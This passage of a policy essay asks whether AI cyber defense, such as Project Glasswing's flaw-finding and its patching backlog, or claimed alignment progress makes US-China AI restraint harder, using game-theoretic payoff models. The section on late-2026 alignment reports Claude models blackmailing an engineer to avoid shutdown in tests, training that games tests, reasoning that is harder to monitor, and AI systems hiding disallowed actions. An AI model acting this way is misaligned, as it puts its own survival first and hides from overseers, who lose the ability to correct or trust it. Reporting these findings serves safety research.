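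Bessent came closest in November, when he argued that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to the Reuters account in AsiaOne. This is a defensive reason to keep building AI, but he was not rejecting a proposed limit, and he said in the same interview that competition would not affect the military understanding. The protection he described was the lead itself, not a new technology that would make the race safe. His argument is another version of the fear of losing to China, and a slowdown that preserved the American lead would address much of that fear.

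A more direct version appears in Improve the News, which summarizes the view that pausing research would be dangerous because defenses against misuse "need hands-on experience". On this view, the need for a defense is a reason to reject restraint. The site does not attribute the view to a named person, so the summary is not evidence of what any government thinks.

Some officials may privately expect AI to secure the country's computer networks but have little reason to say so, because fear of China is already reason enough not to slow down. Reagan had to choose between confining SDI to laboratories and losing a deal on missiles, and his choice showed how much he valued the defense. Trump and Xi have not faced a comparable choice, because neither has publicly offered to cap AI development if the other does the same. For now, the idea that a promised defense is blocking an AI agreement rests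 on analogy with missile defense.

Some AI leaders see the hope of better defenses as a reason for restraint, because people need time to build and install them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the July incident that the industry might have to slow down "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden" against new AI capabilities, according to Axios. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be "among our best tools for defending" against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, but he still favors pacing.

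One difficulty with their position is that a slowdown would also delay the stronger models that defenders want. A company using AI to find and repair software flaws, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing, might get better results from next year's model than from this year's. If defenders already know about more flaws than they can fix, extra time will help them more than a better tool for finding flaws. But a slowdown could leave the worst flaws open for longer if current models cannot find them, especially if attackers elsewhere did not slow down.

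## AI cyber defense and Project Glasswing

An AI model that finds flaws in software can help defenders fix them before attackers use them. Anthropic has been trying this since April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to models that the company considered too dangerous to release to everyone. These models have found flaws much faster than people can fix them.

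### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an outsider can use to crash it, steal data or take control. An exploit is a working method of doing so. Removing a vulnerability takes five steps, and any of them can stall:

1. Discovery: The model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, and tries to make it fail. This used to depend on a small number of experts. A model can still miss the subtlest flaws.
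2. Confirmation: Someone reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is. Models report some flaws that are not real, so skipping this step leaves the checking to the people who maintain the program.
3. Disclosure: The finder tells the maintainers privately. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if the maintainers are quicker. Many maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, are volunteers who cannot keep up with the reports they get.
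4. Patching: The maintainers write a correction, check that it breaks nothing else, and release it.
5. Installation: Everyone who runs the program has to update it. A hospital or water utility may need to take equipment offline to do this, and the makers of old machines may no longer issue patches.

Anthropic's model found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have patched it, but each device stays vulnerable until someone installs the new version.

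The delay between a patch's release and its installation is dangerous because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that a freely available Chinese model could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a paper from the think tank IAPS, reports that the average time from disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. That average covers only the minority of flaws that attackers exploit, but a utility that installs patches every three months is far too slow to protect itself against those.

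### What Project Glasswing has found and fixed

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. They and more than 40 other organizations could use a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own code and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It called the project a step toward "giving defenders a durable advantage".

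According to Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Businesses using a related Anthropic product on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

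Progress was much slower in open-source software, where Anthropic had to send its findings to other people. Anthropic (2026) tracks this work on a public dashboard. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserved the dashboard's May figures for disclosure and patching, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the other May figures.

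| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6 percent to 12 percent, but the number still unpatched tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in the 164 days between the two dates, a little over three a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

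The real backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, and some will be false alarms. The company also thinks it misses some patches that maintainers release quietly. Still, the figures for serious flaws were not much better in May, when maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 reported to them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

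A harsher assessment from the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, up by 15 since September. The ledger withholds many details until the disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap between 217 and 629. VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94 percent of the flaws its reviewers checked were real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws the maintainers do not intend to fix, so it overstates how many findings are useful.

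VulnCheck has linked 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited, which it takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But vulnerabilities usually enter the public catalogue after maintainers have had a chance to fix them, so early patching would also result in few exploited vulnerabilities.

When Anthropic (2026) announced a wider program called the Cyber Mission in October, it admitted that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It now offers open-source projects an optional service that sends them reports no human has reviewed. This removes a bottleneck at Anthropic but gives maintainers more to check. According to VulnCheck, curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it had received from the service and confirmed six, all of low severity. Curl is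 only one project, and a very well-examined one. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with serious reports, which excludes many of those that most need help. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the company has separately set aside $35 million in credits for groups helping maintainers.

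### Whether defenders will come out ahead

Optimists point out that software companies can search their own code before releasing it, while attackers usually have to wait for the release. Each version of a program contains a finite number of flaws, so a defender who keeps removing them should eventually run short of serious ones. Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer of Firefox, says in Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla fits this argument well because it employs engineers who can fix its code and can update most users' browsers automatically.

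The argument depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the defender's model finds 90 of them, and an attacker's model has an 80 percent chance of finding any flaw that remains. If the defender fixes all 90, the attacker finds about 8 of the last 10, and probably fewer because those are the hardest to find. If the defender fixes only one in eight of the flaws it finds, roughly the rate for Anthropic's open-source reports, 89 remain and the attacker finds about 71. Even if the defender's model found all 100, the attacker would still find about 70 unless the defender also fixed flaws faster.

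New code also brings new flaws. Checking it before release should help, and some Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview for this. But pre-release checks do nothing for software already running in power stations and factories. In a 2024 survey of 150 organizations cited by IAPS, only 15 percent patched their industrial systems at least monthly. Almost half said they lacked people or expertise, and almost half worried about shutting operations down. Such infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", according to a source quoted in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026). To reach more of these systems, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations into Glasswing in June, including power, water and healthcare providers.

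Attackers are getting better models too. In April Mythos Preview failed a UK government test that simulated an attack on an industrial system, but by late May it had solved both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. Anthropic can block harmful requests to its own models and close the accounts of people who misuse them. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model after its release, because anyone can download and run it.

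In October 2026, Barry estimated for the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier on cyber (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in August. Other estimates are similar or shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, found that a model Z.ai released in June had cyber skills similar to those of an Anthropic model from February.

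Anthropic thinks the head start it gave Glasswing's partners is already over. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards give malicious users much more capability. Epoch's less alarming estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both can be right if GLM-5.3 does the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less well. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's newer Fable 5 on one test of finding known flaws, but SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it trailed Western models on other security and coding tests.

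On this evidence, defenders who control their own code and can update it quickly have a good chance of coming out ahead of attackers. Volunteers with long backlogs and operators of old equipment have much worse odds, and many well-defended companies depend on both groups.

### A defense that is itself a frontier model

Negotiators could limit missile interceptors without limiting intercontinental missiles because the two are different machines. But an AI model that can find a software flaw for defenders to fix can usually also help someone exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" for this reason.

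Capping the capabilities of frontier models would therefore limit the defense too. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which it said was better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessor (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). A cap agreed in the summer might have denied defenders that improvement.

This changes the problem in the Builder and Rival example. Rival feared a deal that capped its missiles but left Builder free to finish a shield. A cap on frontier models would instead hold back both sides' attacks and defenses. That should reassure Rival, but it makes signing less attractive to Builder, which would have to give up future improvements in its own protection.

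An exemption for defensive models would bring back Rival's original fear, since an exempt model could also be used to attack. Biodefense laboratories posed a similar problem in 2001. Negotiators could instead allow strong models and restrict who uses them, much as Anthropic does by vetting security professionals for three levels of access. This works for a company that can see its customers' requests, but a foreign government cannot see what an intelligence agency does with the same model.

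China has some reason to see Mythos as a weapon. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised safer software but also argued that the new cyber capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to "maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". It named China among the governments whose hackers threatened critical infrastructure.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define (Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). eWeek reports that the order forced Anthropic to disable one of the two, Fable 5, worldwide. A successor, Fable 5.1, was generally available by October, but other countries had seen that Washington could take away an American defensive tool at short notice. That makes any promise to share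 such a tool less credible. Gorbachev similarly doubted Reagan's offer to share missile defense.

Goldstein also mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. He does not identify the reports, and he only presumes that the targets were China and Iran. This is weak evidence of what the agency did, but Chinese military planners would probably take it seriously.

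The United States also has reason to suspect China. According to IAPS, the Chinese state collects newly discovered software flaws and either reports them to developers or keeps them for attacks. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of a hacking operation.

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restrictions on access to Mythos. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have access to advanced defensive tools. Z.ai gains commercially from this argument, but many maintainers who lack help are in the groups it named. The company also delayed the release of the model's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was short and voluntary, but it shows that a Chinese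 developer will sometimes hold back a model because of its cyber abilities.

### Staying ahead or gaining time

Glasswing gives defenders an advantage only while their models are better than the attackers'. If American companies stopped improving their models and everyone else continued, open-weight models would erase that lead. IAPS wants the United States to preserve the lead by keeping its export controls on advanced chips. The lead also depends on keeping thieves out of the data centers that hold the models.

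A slowdown on both sides would have a different effect. Suppose defenders need nine months to write and install patches for most of the flaws a new model can find, and attackers get a comparable model after six and a half months.

| | Months before attackers catch up | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| The leader alone delays its next model by three months | 3.5 | 5.5 |
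| Everyone pauses for three months after the leader's release | 9.5 | 0 |

The second row describes the leader's next model, which arrives three months late and so has a shorter lead. The joint pause in the third row closes the gap for one generation of models, but the next generation would again have 2.5 months of exposure. Lasting protection would require a slower pace of development. If every developer took 50 percent longer to make the same progress, attackers would need 9.75 months to catch up each time.

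The nine-month figure is invented, and the true figure varies widely. A browser maker may need only weeks and gain little from a pause. The owner of a 20-year-old control system that no longer receives patches would still be unsafe after a pause of several years. A pause would most help those in between, such as maintainers with a long list of confirmed flaws and companies that install updates every few months.

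A pause would also delay models that might write patches better and so speed up repairs. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. However, Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human capacity to check reports and to design and deploy patches. The open-source figures since May support this, because maintainers patched only 532 flaws while the models flagged almost 15,000 new candidates. More money for maintainers would probably reduce the danger more than another improvement in finding flaws.

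Glasswing's record so far therefore supports a joint slowdown more than it undermines one, as long as defenders use the time for repairs. The slowdown would have to include the developers of open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. It also could not withdraw GLM-5.3, which attackers would keep using against any flaw left unpatched.

Anthropic called for a decisive lead in its April announcement. A report it published in June, quoted by Goldstein, said that slowing AI development to gain time "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. A joint slowdown that preserves the American lead, as Amodei later proposed, would be consistent with both positions.

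### Patching as a benefit rivals could share

A patch to widely used open-source software protects both Chinese and American computers, and companies in both countries are already looking for flaws in it. Z.ai reported using GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities, some about 40 years old, in 269 projects, according to SC Media. American and Chinese researchers have probably found many of the same ones.

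The two governments could agree to have their companies report serious flaws in shared software within a fixed time, and to help pay for the repairs. This would leave both free to build stronger models, so it would not be a restraint agreement. But it would reduce what each could lose if the other broke a later agreement to slow down, which is the insurance effect described in the first section. It would also reveal less than sharing a missile shield, because a bug report reveals a flaw in a public program but very little about the model that found it.

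Each government would still want to keep some flaws secret for its own spies and military, and the other would have trouble detecting this. Anthropic already has a practice that could help a little. When it finds a flaw, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details. The hash reveals nothing by itself, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that they match. A similar record could show how long a company had waited before reporting a flaw, but not whether a government was hiding others.

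Cheating would do less damage here than under a cap on missiles, because every flaw that either side reported would still get fixed. Hoarding flaws may also become less worthwhile. IAPS notes that a secret flaw loses strategic value as more people find it independently, and stronger models make independent discovery more likely. But a government with enough computing power could search for new flaws in a particular target whenever it needed them.

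Publication would need careful timing. If Chinese and American maintainers received a vulnerability report at the same time but one country's networks took months longer to install the patch, the other country could attack those networks in the meantime. Both governments would have to speed up patching at home before they could safely share everything they found.

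## Claims that AI alignment is solved or soon will be

A government that fears nobody could stop or correct a very powerful AI has a reason not to build one. A breakthrough in alignment would weaken that reason. It could affect negotiations much as a missile shield does, by lowering the expected harm of going without an agreement, although it would not protect anyone from a rival's weapons.

Misplaced confidence in AI alignment would be more dangerous than misplaced confidence in missile defense was. If Reagan had deployed a shield that did not work, American missiles would still have given the Soviet Union reason not to attack. A state that wrongly believes alignment is solved may build a system that harms its own people, its rival and everyone else.

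### Why a race to superintelligence may be a trust dilemma

Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who want the United States to race to build it assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. A decisive lead over every other country's AI probably requires very fast progress, which would leave researchers little time to develop methods of control.

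Katzke and Futerman also warn that a rival might attack the project before it was finished, and that the few people who controlled the AI could escape democratic checks at home.

They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to anything else but would rather race than hold back alone. Neither therefore wants to break a treaty that it expects the other to keep, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race, arguing that racing is not in a state's own interest once the state counts the risks.

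If this is right, verification can be imperfect as long as it makes each side confident enough that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about this, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that satellites can see. They concede that verification would be harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

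### How optimism changes the choice

Suppose winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth 100 to a state, loss of control is worth −400, and mutual restraint is worth 50. If p is the chance of losing control, racing while the rival holds back is worth 100(1 − p) − 400p, or 100 − 500p. This is more than mutual restraint is worth when p is below 10 percent. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent expects 75 from racing, so it prefers to race. If the true risk is 30 percent, racing is worth −50.

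Suppose both states race and each has an even chance of finishing first. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state would consider a rival's decisive advantage no better than loss of control, so a rival's victory is also worth −400.

| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 | −400 |
| Race, believing the risk is 30 percent | −50 | −225 |
| Race, believing the risk is 5 percent | 75 | −162.5 |

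A government that believes the risk is 30 percent does best by copying its rival, so it faces a trust dilemma. If it believes the risk is 5 percent, it does better by racing whatever its rival does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. One optimistic government is enough to cause a race, because the other will race too once it expects its rival to, even if it still thinks the risk is 30 percent.

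Smaller changes in belief also matter because they affect how much verification a deal needs. With these numbers, a government that puts the risk at 30 percent will hold back if it is at least 64 percent sure that its rival is doing the same. If it puts the risk at 15 percent, it has to be about 89 percent sure, and at 10 percent it has to be certain. Alignment progress could therefore make an existing inspection system inadequate well before it persuaded anyone that the problem was solved.

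Fear of a rival can lead a state to race even when it has little optimism about alignment. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. Under their assumptions, building it is the less dangerous choice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Such a government would need both better evidence about alignment and evidence that its rival was holding back before it stopped racing.

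However, alignment addresses only one of the three dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe. If a race also carried a 15 percent chance of a war as harmful as losing control, mutual restraint would still be the better choice in this example, even with perfectly reliable AI.

### When safer technology increases the danger

The discussion so far has assumed that the optimistic government is wrong about the risk. Real progress in alignment would reduce the risk, but it could also encourage states to build more powerful systems sooner. Several researchers have tried to work out when this effect, a form of risk compensation, would cancel the benefit.

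Their work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety, which pushes the others to do the same. How far they go depends partly on their "enmity". As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, a team with an enmity of 0 is as happy for its rival to win as to win itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

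In a simple version, two teams know each other's skill. Each team's score is its skill minus its level of safety, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the chance of avoiding a disaster. The higher score wins. The leading team can raise its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the other team would prefer to overtake it by being less careful. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity rises to 1, that chance rises to 80 percent.

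Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other. This complicates verification, because inspectors who check for compliance may also reveal who is ahead. But the model does not include agreements between teams, so it leaves out the main benefit of inspections.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) examines what happens when a dangerous technology becomes safer. In its model, two states compete to use the technology first, and one knows more about it than the other. In each period a state can wait and perhaps learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

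In the paper's low-enmity example, losing the race is 30 percent as bad as a disaster. Suppose the most powerful version has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Both states then wait, and if the one that is behind catches up, they use the weaker version. With the paper's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4 percent. If researchers reduce the risk of the powerful version to 15 percent, both states deploy the most powerful version they have without waiting, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 16 percent. Further progress helps, because the states can't become any more reckless. Cutting the risk to 8 percent lowers the overall chance to about 9 percent, which is still more than twice the original figure.

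Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous overall, but it also makes safety research more likely to help. States that badly want to win will deploy the powerful version even when it is very risky, so making it safer has less effect on whether they deploy it.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a related model of competing AI developers. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* compares safety research to seat belts and bicycle helmets, which are usually worthwhile even if people who use them take more risks. In the model, safety research always reduces the danger once developers are near a "performance boundary", where accepting more risk would gain them almost nothing. It can increase total risk only under restrictive assumptions, including that it improves safety equally well at every level of performance.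 Modeling Cooperation calls this outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

| | Safer technology can raise total risk | Safer technology lowers total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility between the competitors | Low or moderate | High |
| Most dangerous versions | Not yet in use | Already in use |
| Safety improvement | Small | Large |
| Performance gained by taking more risk | Substantial | Very little |

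A partial loss of the benefit seems much more likely than a complete reversal, but lower risk could still make restraint harder to sustain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share a risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Keeping to a slower pace is also harder when their capabilities are hidden. Governments might respond differently from the firms in this model.

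Real progress in alignment would probably reduce the danger today, because the United States and China are already hostile and their developers already push capabilities hard. But under an agreement to hold back, the most dangerous systems would no longer be in use and relations might be better, so a modest improvement in safety could tempt one side to resume building them. Negotiators could reduce that temptation by deciding in advance how much evidence of safety would justify relaxing the limits.

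A claimed breakthrough could also lead the country that is behind to take more risks. Stafford and colleagues found that a hostile state may take more risks when it is behind but still has a reasonable chance of winning than when it has caught up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race game also chose unsafe development more often when they were losing. The players were not governments, but a government that heard its rival announce a solution to alignment might well conclude that it had little time left to catch up safely.

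### Where alignment stood in late 2026

Predictions of a quick solution have been wrong before, or at least premature. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. OpenAI disbanded the team after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. The four years do not end until July 2027, but Leike, who is now at Anthropic, co-wrote a May 2026 report that calls the alignment of superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem".

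That report, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), also offers some of the more encouraging evidence. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. This reduced its average rate of misbehavior on three tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

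Training on material that was much less similar worked even better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These conversations matched the earlier approach's best results with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent.

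Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases close to the test could improve the test score without improving behavior on separate audits. This makes claims that alignment is solved hard to judge, because a developer could report excellent results after fixing little beyond the behavior it tested. Their experiments used small and medium-sized models, and they could not be sure that the methods would keep working on more capable ones.

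Researchers have also made progress in having AI do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude agents ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods reduced all ten and beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. If AI can do this work quickly and cheaply, the hope of a solution within a few years is more reasonable than it was in 2023. But researchers already had good tests for these problems. An AI's work is much harder to check on problems that people do not know how to measure, and a mistaken or deceptive answer could go unnoticed.

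By December, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, was less optimistic about how well alignment training carries over to new situations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently affect only a narrow range of situations. This is consistent with the May results, which showed that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, but it suggests that developers had not turned those results into a dependable method for their newest models.

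Lindsey is also concerned that models are becoming harder to monitor. Researchers have relied partly on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than its predecessors could without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Some AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

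*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources described the debate to Mills. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. However, OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

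People disagree about whether alignment is solved partly because they have different AI models in mind. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a November 2025 post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. Someone who hears only the judgment about current models could easily think the problem is nearly solved, but the worry about future models matters more for a decision about racing to superintelligence.

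A government cannot determine from this evidence whether the risk of losing control is above or below 10 percent. A model that never blackmails anyone in a test may still behave badly in a situation that nobody thought to test, and a high failure rate on a fictional dilemma does not mean that a catastrophe is likely. But the evidence does make it hard to justify confidence that the risk is low, and a government in the example would need that confidence to prefer racing to mutual restraint.

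### Sharing alignment methods with a rival

Alignment progress could also make an agreement easier to reach. If one country lost control of a superintelligence, the damage would probably spread beyond its borders, so each country benefits when the other can control what it builds. Washington had no comparable reason to help Moscow with missile defense.

Alignment methods are also easier to share than the missile shield Reagan offered Gorbachev. Anthropic has published the work by Kutasov, Chen and their colleagues, and Chinese laboratories can use it without relying on an American promise. Explaining how to train a model to give ethical advice reveals much less about a country's military weaknesses than explaining how its missile defense works.

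Sharing can be part of a larger bargain. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides gain enough to keep the pact without outside enforcement. In a pact like this, the United States might offer China help with medical AI or with making ordinary commercial models safer in return for China's agreement not to build superintelligence.

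Better alignment can also reduce the harm a state suffers if its rival cheats, which makes signing a deal less frightening. In the earlier example, suppose that a rival's victory with an obedient AI would be worth −100 to a state instead of −400, because relations between the two countries are better. If the state holds back while its rival secretly races, its expected payoff is −190 when the risk of losing control is 30 percent, but −115 when the risk is 5 percent. However, the lower risk also makes cheating more attractive, so better alignment helps in this way only if inspections are good enough to deter cheating.

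This insurance disappears if a state considers a rival's victory as bad as loss of control, as Katzke and Futerman assume. Holding back while the rival races then has a payoff of −400 whether or not the rival's AI obeys orders. By contrast, Katzke and Futerman recount that the physicist Arthur Compton thought during the Second World War that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity with the first atomic test. But they do not expect governments to think this way, because governments put national survival first.

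Some governments might fear a rival's obedient AI more than an unreliable one. An AI that does not follow orders makes a poor weapon, and a rival worried about losing control may hesitate to build or use it. Good alignment would remove that hesitation. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Chinese officials who took this seriously would have little reason to be reassured by evidence that American AI does what its owners want, and would probably want limits on how powerful it could become, however well aligned it was.

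## Defensive acceleration as an alternative or a companion to restraint

Defensive acceleration means speeding up protective technologies so that they stay ahead of harmful ones. A government could do this instead of limiting AI, or it could do both. The idea's best-known advocate is Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He wants faster progress on vaccines and secure software, but he has also proposed a way to shut down most of the world's AI computing power for a year or two.

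### From Bostrom to Buterin

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an earlier version, called differential technological development, in *Existential Risks* (2002). The danger from a technology depends partly on which others arrive before it, so Bostrom wanted people to speed up protective technologies and delay harmful ones. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

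Deciding which technologies are protective can be difficult. Bostrom thought superintelligence was worth getting early because people would have to face its dangers eventually, and because it could shorten the period between the invention of destructive nanomachines and the arrival of defenses against them. Someone who considers superintelligence the greater danger could apply the same principle and try to delay it. Bostrom also welcomed technologies that help attackers and defenders equally if "responsible" countries developed them, because they would add to those countries' superiority over potential enemies. Rivals are unlikely to agree on which countries are responsible. Bostrom did not see defense as a replacement for agreements, since he recommended a gradual move away from national strength and toward an international system that could prevent arms races.

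*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024) recommends delaying or halting risky technologies in some cases, and favoring three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Defensive technologies protect people from harm, safety technologies make the risky technology itself less dangerous, and substitutes offer similar benefits with less risk, as low-emission energy does. This approach works only if someone can predict a technology's effects and change when it arrives, which Sandbrink thinks is sometimes possible.

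Buterin named his version d/acc in a November 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, described the essay as combining many ideas that people often think conflict. Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc* (January 2025), deals much more directly with whether to slow AI down.

### Clean air, secure software and better information

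Buterin illustrates d/acc with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has already stopped two earlier outbreaks. When a new virus appears, people update their pocket air testers to detect it, and within weeks any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open instructions. Most people change nothing, because the buildings they use already filter the air. About 60 percent wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak.

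Partial protection can stop an epidemic because each infection it prevents also prevents later ones. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If air filtering stops half of those infections, the number falls to 1.5, and the outbreak still grows. If masks and staying home stop 40 percent of the rest, the number falls to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. Together these measures stop 70 percent of the infections each person would otherwise cause. A missile shield that stopped 70 percent of 1,000 warheads would still let 300 through.

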